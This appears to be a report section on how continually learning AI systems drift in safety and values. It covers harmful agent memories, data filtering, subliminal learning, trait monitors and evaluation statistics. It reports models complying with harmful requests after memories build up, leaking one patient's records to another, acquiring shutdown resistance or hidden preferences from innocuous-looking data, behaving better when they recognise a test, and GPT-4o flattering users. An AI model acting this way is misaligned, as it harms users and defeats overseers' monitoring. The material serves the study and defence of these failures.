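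*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models with similar records and found the same weakness in all but one. In customer service, the records raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 100%. In medicine, they raised the rate for ten of the models from 0% to between 50% and 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, with or without the records. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 cases in total, but Claude's result suggests that training can make a model resistant to this kind of memory.

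### Memories of harmless tasks

The coding agent's prompt grew as its memory built up, and a long prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect memories only from harmless tasks, such as ordinary web browsing, then tested them on harmful requests. For comparison, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows attack success rates for web tasks.

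| Model | Before | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The increase therefore came from what the memories contained. Claude's small rise could be chance on its own, but attack success rose in all seven models Zhao and colleagues tested, both on the web and in simulated household tasks. It rose early as memories accumulated, then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Retrieving more memories for each task also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

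Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, either with general steps or with an action that is dangerous in some settings, such as lighting a flame. They contained nothing about when to stop. In some cases, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly. These made up 39% of Claude's cases in the household tests and 5% of GPT-4o's on the web. Such a memory makes an agent better at carrying out harmful requests but not more willing to do so, so attack success rates somewhat overstate the change in willingness.

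Zhao and colleagues then added memories of harmful tasks, as would happen in real use. The attack success rate rose further when the memories showed the agents carrying out harmful requests. Memories of refusals largely prevented the rise, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. Models trained with Dark Experience Replay had a similar problem, so storing what a model learns in memories instead of weights does not remove the conflict between safety and usefulness.

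### Patient records in the wrong reply

Notes that contain only facts can also do harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and family history. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply.

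To measure such failures, they simulated about 4,000 routine interactions at a medical practice and saved the assistant's memory after every 200. They then tested each saved version on the same 40 requests, with and without its memory, and counted only the failures that the memory had caused. Using the same requests each time matters because violations can rise for other reasons. In a separate test on real company emails, violations rose over time even for an assistant with no memory, as the emails became more sensitive.

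The violation rate generally rose as memory accumulated. In this simulation and a similar one at a university, it reached 30% to 50% for designs that searched their whole history. These rates apply to requests chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot test. Designs that mainly used recent interactions stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. Summaries added another risk. In one example, an assistant combined two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

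### Inspecting, filtering and deleting memories

All this damage is easier to undo than damage to weights. If the weights have not changed, emptying the memory restores the original model exactly. A developer who updates weights can also go back to an old copy, but loses everything the model has learned since. With a readable store, the hospital can delete one entry and keep the rest. Shao and colleagues could trace the agent's collapse to a particular refund because they could read its history.

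A developer can also check memories just before the agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that uses the request and the retrieved notes to predict whether the reply will contain a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical simulation and 98.4% in the university one. Judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, but the agent can respond by dropping the suspicious notes or answering without memory, which usually does little harm.

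Another option is to screen notes before they enter the store. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lists several recent methods, including one that accepts a new skill only after testing it on separate tasks and one that updates or removes memories based on how useful they prove. Judging memories by usefulness is risky, because the refund had earned a high rating and would have looked like a useful lesson.

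Instructions to the agent are less reliable. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Liu and colleagues found that a similar prompt cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with misleading memories, also found safety instructions unreliable. In one of its examples, an agent with a tool for correcting its memory spotted the misleading entry and answered safely.

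But agents may not be good at maintaining their own memories. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested four recent models that could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. All four at first did better than they had without memory, but then got worse, and one ended below its no-memory level. The experiment measured task success rather than safety, but an agent that damages its useful notes is unlikely to preserve its safe ones reliably.

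Deletion also requires knowing what to delete. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless memories do more damage in larger numbers, so there may be no single bad entry to find. If the agent has already summarised a note, deleting the original leaves the summary in place. Knowledge stored in a memory model or a memory layer is even harder to remove. A developer can discard the whole module, or save the old values of the entries an update changes and restore them later. But restoring them also undoes any later updates to the same entries.

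The hospital could avoid much of this by having the assistant look up the new dose in a guideline document and keep no notes on how clinicians react to its warnings. The studies that found weaker refusals used records of what agents had done and how it had turned out, not reference documents written by staff. But without such records, the assistant would learn no skills from its work, and learning skills is much of the reason for wanting a model that keeps learning.

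## Studies of sorting training data into factual and value-laden

Instead of protecting the assistant's weights, the hospital could filter the guidelines, conversations and case records the assistant learns from, removing anything likely to shift its values.

Labelling each item as a fact or a value would not be enough to protect a model's values. Words like "negligent" both describe and evaluate, and the economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's politics were all factually defensible. Researchers therefore try to predict how training on an item will change a model by reading the item, comparing the model's activations on it with those on harmful text, or calculating how it would change the weights.

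### Reading the data

Reading training data often fails to reveal how it will affect a model when the data looks ordinary. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that resemble normal training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. A model trained on one of these datasets, a set of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers, from Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed each effect by training a small model on the dataset and having another model judge its answers to a fixed set of prompts.

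Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each participant read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each. Participants first saw ten examples from a dataset and could open all of the roughly 150. One of the nine datasets was an attention check that showed its behaviour openly, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

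| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset produced | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Guessing scores 50% on the looser count because many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, which also makes the 86% less impressive. Two-thirds of the datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would probably have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the target. The stricter count is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol predicts such effects better than people do, though it still missed the target in 43% of trials.

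These figures don't estimate how often a reader would miss a problem in ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with hidden effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some didn't reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again. But the participants knew that every dataset had an effect, and they chose from a list of eight effects. A screener at the hospital would have no such list. Data with hidden effects can also arise by accident, as Anthropic found when business training made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

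Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether forecasters could predict if training would cause a problem at all, which is what a screener needs to know. Each forecaster received a description of a model, a sample of a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy, and estimated the probability that training would meaningfully increase that failure. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about what random guessing would achieve. It may be easier to predict the direction in which a dataset will change a model than whether the change will be large enough to matter.

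Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task up. One model searches the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and another scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression then gives the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b.

Here α is how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs, γ is the dataset's score for that failure, B is its highest score for any failure, and b is how often the model already shows the failure. The weights w come from earlier results with other models and datasets. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Of the two scores from reading the data, γ and B, it relied almost entirely on B, so a general push towards bad conduct predicted a failure better than a push towards that particular failure.

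Forecasts that worked well for a whole dataset did not reliably show which items to filter out. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to help a classifier remove some of 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining conversations usually became less misaligned than models trained on all of them, but the results were mixed compared with deleting the same number at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

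### Comparing activations

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, or LARF, ranks items by the model's activations. Its makers first look for the layer that affects refusals most by rescaling weights and counting mistaken refusals, as in SPPFT. They strengthen and weaken each layer by a fraction α, either 0.1 or 0.2, and measure its sensitivity as the larger of the two values of

k = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α.

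If the model refuses 60 requests with a layer strengthened using α = 0.1 and 40 with the layer weakened using the same α, k is (60 − 40)/0.1, or 200. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in two Llama models and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

The researchers then run the model on a set of harmful requests, once with refusals as the answers and once with harmful answers. They average that layer's activations for each version and give every training item the score

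score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe),

where r is the layer's activation at the end of the item and cos is cosine similarity. An item with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2 and ranks as riskier than one with 0.6 and 0.6.

LARF is good at finding damaging examples. Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF scored highest raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 3.5% to 39.0%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%. Scoring the dataset took half an hour on one graphics processor.

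Removing the riskiest items helped much less. The researchers dropped the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from sets of 10,000. Compared with dropping 2,000 at random, this cut attack success by 4 to 6 percentage points after training on programming and by less than one point after training on math. After training on medical questions, it cut attack success by about 5 points in Qwen2.5 but by less than one in the two Llama models. The models learned their tasks equally well either way. The researchers acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

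### Estimating the effect through gradients

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* estimates how each item would move the weights. The researchers train one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, and record the direction in which each copy moved. For every training item, they calculate the update Δ from a single training step, scale it to length 1, and compute

risk = Δ · d − Δ · s.

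Here d is the danger direction and s is the safety direction, both also of length 1. Suppose d is (1, 0) and s is (0, 1). An update of (0.6, 0.8) has a risk of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and an update of (0.8, −0.6) has a risk of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The method calculates this risk for each weight matrix and adds up the results.

The researchers tested the scores by using them to rank the examples in Dolly, taking five groups of 1,000 ranging from the riskiest to the safest, and training a separate model on each group. They did the same with LARF's scores. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

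| Model and score | Riskiest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient score | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, LARF | 84% | 71% | 13% | 19% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient score | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LARF | 61% | 69% | 33% | 44% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B, gradient score | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, LARF | 1% | 3% | 16% | 7% | 2% |

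The gradient score ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests, which covered two datasets and two ways of finding the danger direction. Scores calculated with Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for a model four times as large, which would save a developer much of the computation. LARF's poor performance on Llama-2 is a reason for caution, though the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method.

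The results don't suggest a natural cut-off between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 37% of harmful requests after training on the middle group, so a developer who discarded only the riskiest fifth could keep a lot of damaging data.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* selects training items by the length of their gradients, so it needs no harmful examples. In each batch, it first drops items with an unusually high or low prediction error. Of the remaining items, it trains on those with gradient lengths closest to the median, about a fifth of the original batch. The reasoning is that items with long gradients tend to undo safety training, while items with very short ones teach the model little.

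The researchers trained models on general instructions, math, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, one after another. Across these stages, the average attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 10.2% with the method, 36.7% after ordinary training and 31.1% after training on a random fifth of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 18.3%, 44.2% and 31.9%, so about half of the improvement in that model came from training on less data. Both models did about as well on the tasks as after ordinary training, but the method needed 51% more computation.

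### Filters that react to format

These methods can flag different kinds of data as potentially harmful. Between 516 and 872 of LARF's 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples were long answers set out point by point, compared with 276 in an average thousand. The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, such as a category or a phrase copied from a passage.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* offers a partial explanation. It found that short answers tend to get higher scores with raw gradients, even though they don't always do more damage, so its method scales every update to the same length. A method that selects items by gradient length can't make that correction. Both filters may therefore be sorting partly by format, which can help predict damage but has little to do with whether an item carries a fact or a value.

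This could be a serious problem for the hospital. An answer that gives the new maximum dose contradicts what the assistant would have said, so it probably has a high prediction error and a large gradient. A filter that drops such answers could remove the new guideline and keep examples of what the assistant already knows.

### False alarms when harmful items are rare

Even a much better filter would flag mostly harmless items if harmful ones were rare. Suppose a deployed model will learn from a million items, 1,000 of which would shift its values, and the filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 harmful items and 19,980 harmless ones.

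| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-shifting | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged items are value-shifting. Reviewing every flagged item at one a minute would take staff 348 hours, and the 100 value-shifting items that were never flagged would still get through. A stricter setting might catch 99% of value-shifting items but wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. It would miss only 10 value-shifting items but discard 99,900 harmless ones.

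False alarms are likely to cluster around sensitive subjects, so losing 2% of the harmless data could matter, even though a random loss of that size hardly would. If 5,000 of the items were about safe dosing and the filter wrongly flagged 3,000 of them, its overall error rate could still be 2%, but the assistant would lose most of what the hospital wanted it to learn.

It is unclear how much harm the 100 missed items would do. Training on a hundred harmful examples alone can ruin a model's refusals, but here they would make up only about 0.01% of the data. The experiments with frozen layers did not settle whether the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data.

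### Traits that no reader can see

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, casts doubt on the example's assumption that each item is either value-shifting or harmless. In Cloud and colleagues' original experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained only on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

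The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a version of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes. An automatic judge discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning. Training a student model on the rest raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference still rose by 18.1 points. The effect was weaker for other animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

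*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of training data it tested, even after filtering by keywords and by GPT-4.1. Researchers still disagree about how subliminal learning works. It is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. One explanation is that the student picks up the trait from a few words or digits that a teacher with a different preference would have chosen differently.

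If so, gradients might help identify influential training items that readers can't spot. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on number sequences, using three ways of estimating how much each item contributes to a student's preference. With the best method, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had the same effect as the whole dataset on Qwen2.5-3B's preference for dogs. The method worked less well for elephants in the same model, and scores for whole items were nearly useless in OLMo-3-7B for every animal except dogs. All three methods also require the developer to know which trait to look for.

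These experiments mostly involve favourite animals, which are much simpler than honesty or concern for patients. But political leanings also passed between models through math solutions, which suggests that the problem extends beyond favourite animals.

### Why single items may be the wrong thing to label

A dataset can have an effect that isn't apparent from any single item in it. Suppose the hospital's records include answers about doses, with warnings for patients and without them for specialists, and each answer suits the person who asked. A dataset containing only the specialists' answers would teach the assistant to leave out warnings, even though a reviewer could rightly approve every item.

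Researchers have produced the same kind of effect by selecting items from existing human preference datasets so that the selection carries a trait that no single item reveals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method for detecting such traits by searching for a prompt that captures what the whole dataset would teach. Given data chosen to convey hostility, the method recovered a prompt about causing people maximum suffering. Labeling each item separately could not have revealed the trait, because the same item could also belong to a harmless selection.

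The effect can also depend on associations the model already has. The forum post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* reports that the broad misalignment in the insecure-code experiment disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class. That request gave the flaws in the code an innocent explanation, so the model may not have associated them with a malicious character.

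However, different models seem to share many of these associations. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using one small model, but 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. This fell to 53% for the datasets whose effect none of their three automatic auditors had identified. A developer can therefore learn something from testing data on a cheaper model first, though the test is less reliable for datasets that auditors miss, where it is most needed.

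The effect can also depend on how the model is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights could change, and 87% of the time when training changed only a rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. They chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly in each case, so the 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result. Even so, labelling the data as either factual or value-laden would be wrong for one of the two students.

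Feng and colleagues also found that penalising changes to the weights can strengthen the hidden trait. They suggest that limits on training favour simple changes, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising each sequence. If developers combine filtering with safeguards that confine updates, a limit that protects refusals might therefore make a hidden preference easier to learn. Using more data doesn't avoid the problem, since the student acquired a strong preference from 500,000 different sequences even when all its weights could change.

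A developer can respond by screening and testing each update as a whole. The hospital could collect a month of material, forecast its combined effect and train a trial copy before changing the assistant, but the assistant would then learn only once a month. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. These checks matter most if the assistant learns from its own conversations, because the same model then writes the data and learns from it. If the hospital had instructed the assistant to keep patients happy, training on its replies might make it permanently eager to please, even if every reply was accurate.

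## Comparing a model before and after an update to detect value drift

The effects of some training data appear only after a model has learned from it, so even a hospital that filters its data has to compare the updated assistant with the old one. It can compare the two versions' written answers or their activations. Written answers are better evidence of how the assistant behaves, but their scores are noisy. Activations can reveal changes that test answers don't show, though they are harder to interpret.

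### Measuring a change of stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how a model's opinions change during training. They started with 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, removed purely factual questions, and kept 550 that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, with 50 on each of 11 topics. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

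Averaging over a topic gives v(s), the model's probability of taking stance s. The drift magnitude is

M(s) = v(s) after training − v(s) before training.

The drift time is the share of training steps that pass before v(s) comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. For example, when the researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. In a run of 1,000 steps, that change would have been nearly complete after 90.

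WildChat and Alpaca are datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the opinions models expressed. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and models trained on WildChat became more neutral. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive, and training on it raised the same Llama model's support for immigration by 0.15. Scores on standard ability tests did not fall. However, these models had only been pretrained beforehand, so a finished assistant with settled opinions might change less. The more neutral answers could also reflect a habit of declining to take sides, which Bhatia and colleagues think came into WildChat from GPT-3.5.

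Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, usually changed these stances little. The preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets tended to express the same stance and differ in style. However, one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs of answers with opposite stances and marked the supportive one as better, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53.

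Google DeepMind found something similar in larger models. Its researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. These versions scored much like the finished products on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating, although the researchers caution that other model families may differ. If the hospital trains its assistant to imitate past conversations, it should therefore measure the assistant's stances early in training as well as at the end.

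### Searching for differences nobody predicted

A fixed set of questions detects only the changes its writers anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) presents an automatic search for other changes. The method groups prompts by subject and has both versions of a model answer them. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each version and describes a difference. A second language model is given that description and a new answer, but is not told which version wrote the answer. It then scores how well the answer fits the first version.

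If the description is accurate, answers from the first version should score higher. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first version outscores a random one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They keep the descriptions that pass a significance test, adjusted for the number of descriptions tested, and have a model summarise the recurring themes. Each description costs about nine cents to generate and test.

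They applied the search to Llama 3 8B after ten sequential ROME edits. One edit inserted the claim that Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Another changed the year in which a Soviet missile entered service. The edited model brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when answering unrelated prompts, and often described entertainers as political figures. It also endorsed dominance more often and was more likely to justify harm or deception. Its answers to yes-or-no versions of the personality questions had barely changed.

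On those questions, 41 of 135 descriptions passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.63, so the differences were real but moderate. The evidence for an ethical shift is weaker than the evidence for a change of topic. The descriptions usually combine several differences, and the test doesn't check them separately. The edited model also often ignored the question, so general damage may explain part of the shift. No run used only one edit, so it is unclear which edit was responsible.

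The search does not seem to produce false differences. On a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from the personality questions passed. The search can miss rare behaviour, though. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two similar methods on a model trained to give risky financial advice. Both detected the harmful advice, but it appeared in only 3.4% of answers to ordinary prompts, so someone who read 20 of those answers would have had an even chance of seeing no harmful advice.

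Both methods also missed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. This assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to the test prompts, and comparing written answers can't reveal a change that doesn't appear in them.

### Movement along trait directions

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors can be used to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

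Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. As with the refusal direction, the trait's direction, d, is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction, here scaled to length 1.

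At intervals during fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 prompts that did not mention these traits and averaged its activations, h. The movement along the trait is

drift = h(now) · d − h(before) · d.

Suppose the direction for honesty is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The projection falls from 2.2 to 2.0, so the model has drifted by −0.2, away from honesty.

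A statistical model then used the seven drifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. The researchers fitted it on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares this method with simpler signals.

| Signal | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
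| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A model can drift without becoming worse. Nghiem and colleagues trained some copies of each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and others on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, the sensible answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones, but misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% in every model. The monitor mostly distinguished the two cases because it used the pattern across all seven traits.

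The alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour, so it is more useful for reducing testing than for giving advance warning. Calibrating it also requires examples of dangerous training, and the calibration may not stay valid. When the researchers applied the alarm to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, the main version missed every dangerous checkpoint. The alarm also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, even after recalibration. A model that learns continually may become misaligned in an earlier update that nobody caught.

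The directions may last longer than the calibration. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished model. The hospital could also track more traits, since *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53. But a model's conduct can change even when a measurement inside it stays stable. For example, probes can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after a model has stopped refusing the harmful ones.

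### Reading what an update taught

Activations can also reveal the subject of an update to someone who has never seen the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the original and the trained model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five positions j, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

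δⱼ = average of (trained activation − original activation).

The researchers converted these differences into words. They also added them to the trained model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated what it had learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers strengthened the difference and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

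A GPT-5 agent used this evidence and up to five questions to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified most of the details in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

These traces come from training data that is all about one subject. A model can predict such data better by always favoring that subject, even when the text it is processing is about something else. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data, the traces shrank. One part web text to ten parts documents clearly reduced them, and with equal amounts the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. One Llama model also learned the documents' facts less well when web text was mixed in.

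Slocum and colleagues used a mixture of equal amounts to implant facts, so an update made in their way might leave little for the method to detect. For the hospital, the method would work best on an update about one drug and worst on one from a month of varied conversations. It would also mainly show staff what the update was about, not whether the assistant's values had changed.

### Noise in safety scores

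A model can get a different safety score each time someone tests it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model and a Mistral model on the Alpaca or Dolly dataset, five times for each combination of model and dataset. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the data. The researchers then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each fulfilled.

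In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Results also varied across repeated tests of a single model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for insults about Asian students, one trained model rebuked the user in one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

The two sources of noise matter for different decisions. A developer has to repeat the training with several seeds to judge whether a training recipe is safe. The hospital is deciding whether to release one updated assistant, so it has to test that assistant repeatedly, with the settings its users will have.

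As a control, Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful compliance rose much less than it did with the datasets' answers, so the damage came mainly from the new content rather than the training process itself.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the old assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests and the new one refuses 96%. The share of harmful requests that get through has doubled, but a small test could easily miss it. For independent samples, the number of prompts needed per model is about

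n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.96, n is about 1,140. A test with 440 prompts has the same power only if the refusal rate drops to about 94.4%.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed to detect a change in refusal rate, because the comparison then depends only on prompts that one version refuses and the other answers. If 2.5% of prompts change from refusal to compliance and 0.5% change the other way, about 590 prompts are enough. Mistakes by an automatic judge increase the number needed. If the judge mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of other answers, true refusal rates of 98% and 96% are measured as 93.2% and 91.4%, and an unpaired test needs about 3,440 prompts per model. Near-copies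 of the same request add less information than an equal number of distinct requests.

### Many small updates

If the hospital updates its assistant daily and tests every version at the 5% level, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the assistant's values never drift. Dividing the 5% threshold by 365 would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%, but each comparison would then need about 3,140 prompts per model. Pope and colleagues use a less strict correction called SAFFRON, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false as results come in.

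Slow drift is harder to catch. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, detecting the first drop, from 98% to 97.9%, would take more than 300,000 prompts per model. After 20 such updates the rate would be 96%, which a test with 1,140 prompts would probably detect, but only if the hospital compares the latest version with the original. Comparing each version with the one before could miss the decline indefinitely.

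*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a statistic that makes individual changes visible:

D = probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request.

D is the share of requests for which the type of response changes, for example from answering to refusing or passing the request to a person. If, out of 1,000 requests, an updated assistant answers 20 that it used to refuse and refuses 20 that it used to answer, the refusal rate is unchanged but D is 4%. Even if D is only 0.5% for each of 40 updates, the first and last versions could disagree on as many as 20% of requests.

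The statistic misses changes within an outcome, such as an answer that still gives the dose but omits the warning. It can also be above zero without any update, because a model that refuses a borderline request half the time will often produce different outcomes on two runs. The hospital should therefore measure how much the old version varies between runs before attributing a difference to the update. *RADE* recommends keeping one fixed set of requests for comparing versions and adding a fresh set that reflects changing use.

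### Models that recognise a test

Both versions may behave better when they recognise a test, so comparing them can mislead if one recognises more tests than the other. Suppose both misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the test cases and the new one 40%, measured misbehaviour falls from 8% to 6%, even though behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

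A developer can separately measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. When Google DeepMind compared Gemini versions, it had another model judge how often each version seemed aware of being tested. It also examined responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, which should look less like a test than invented dilemmas do. The hospital could likewise use past requests, provided it protects patients' privacy.

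Measuring activations on neutral prompts may reduce the problem of models behaving differently under evaluation, because the model doesn't write an answer that it could tailor to the evaluation. But Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on models that deliberately behave this way, so it is unclear whether it would work on them.

### Blocking an update or undoing it

Developers can use a comparison to block an update before release (gating) or to restore the previous version afterwards. OpenAI has done both. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that led the model to flatter users, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later.

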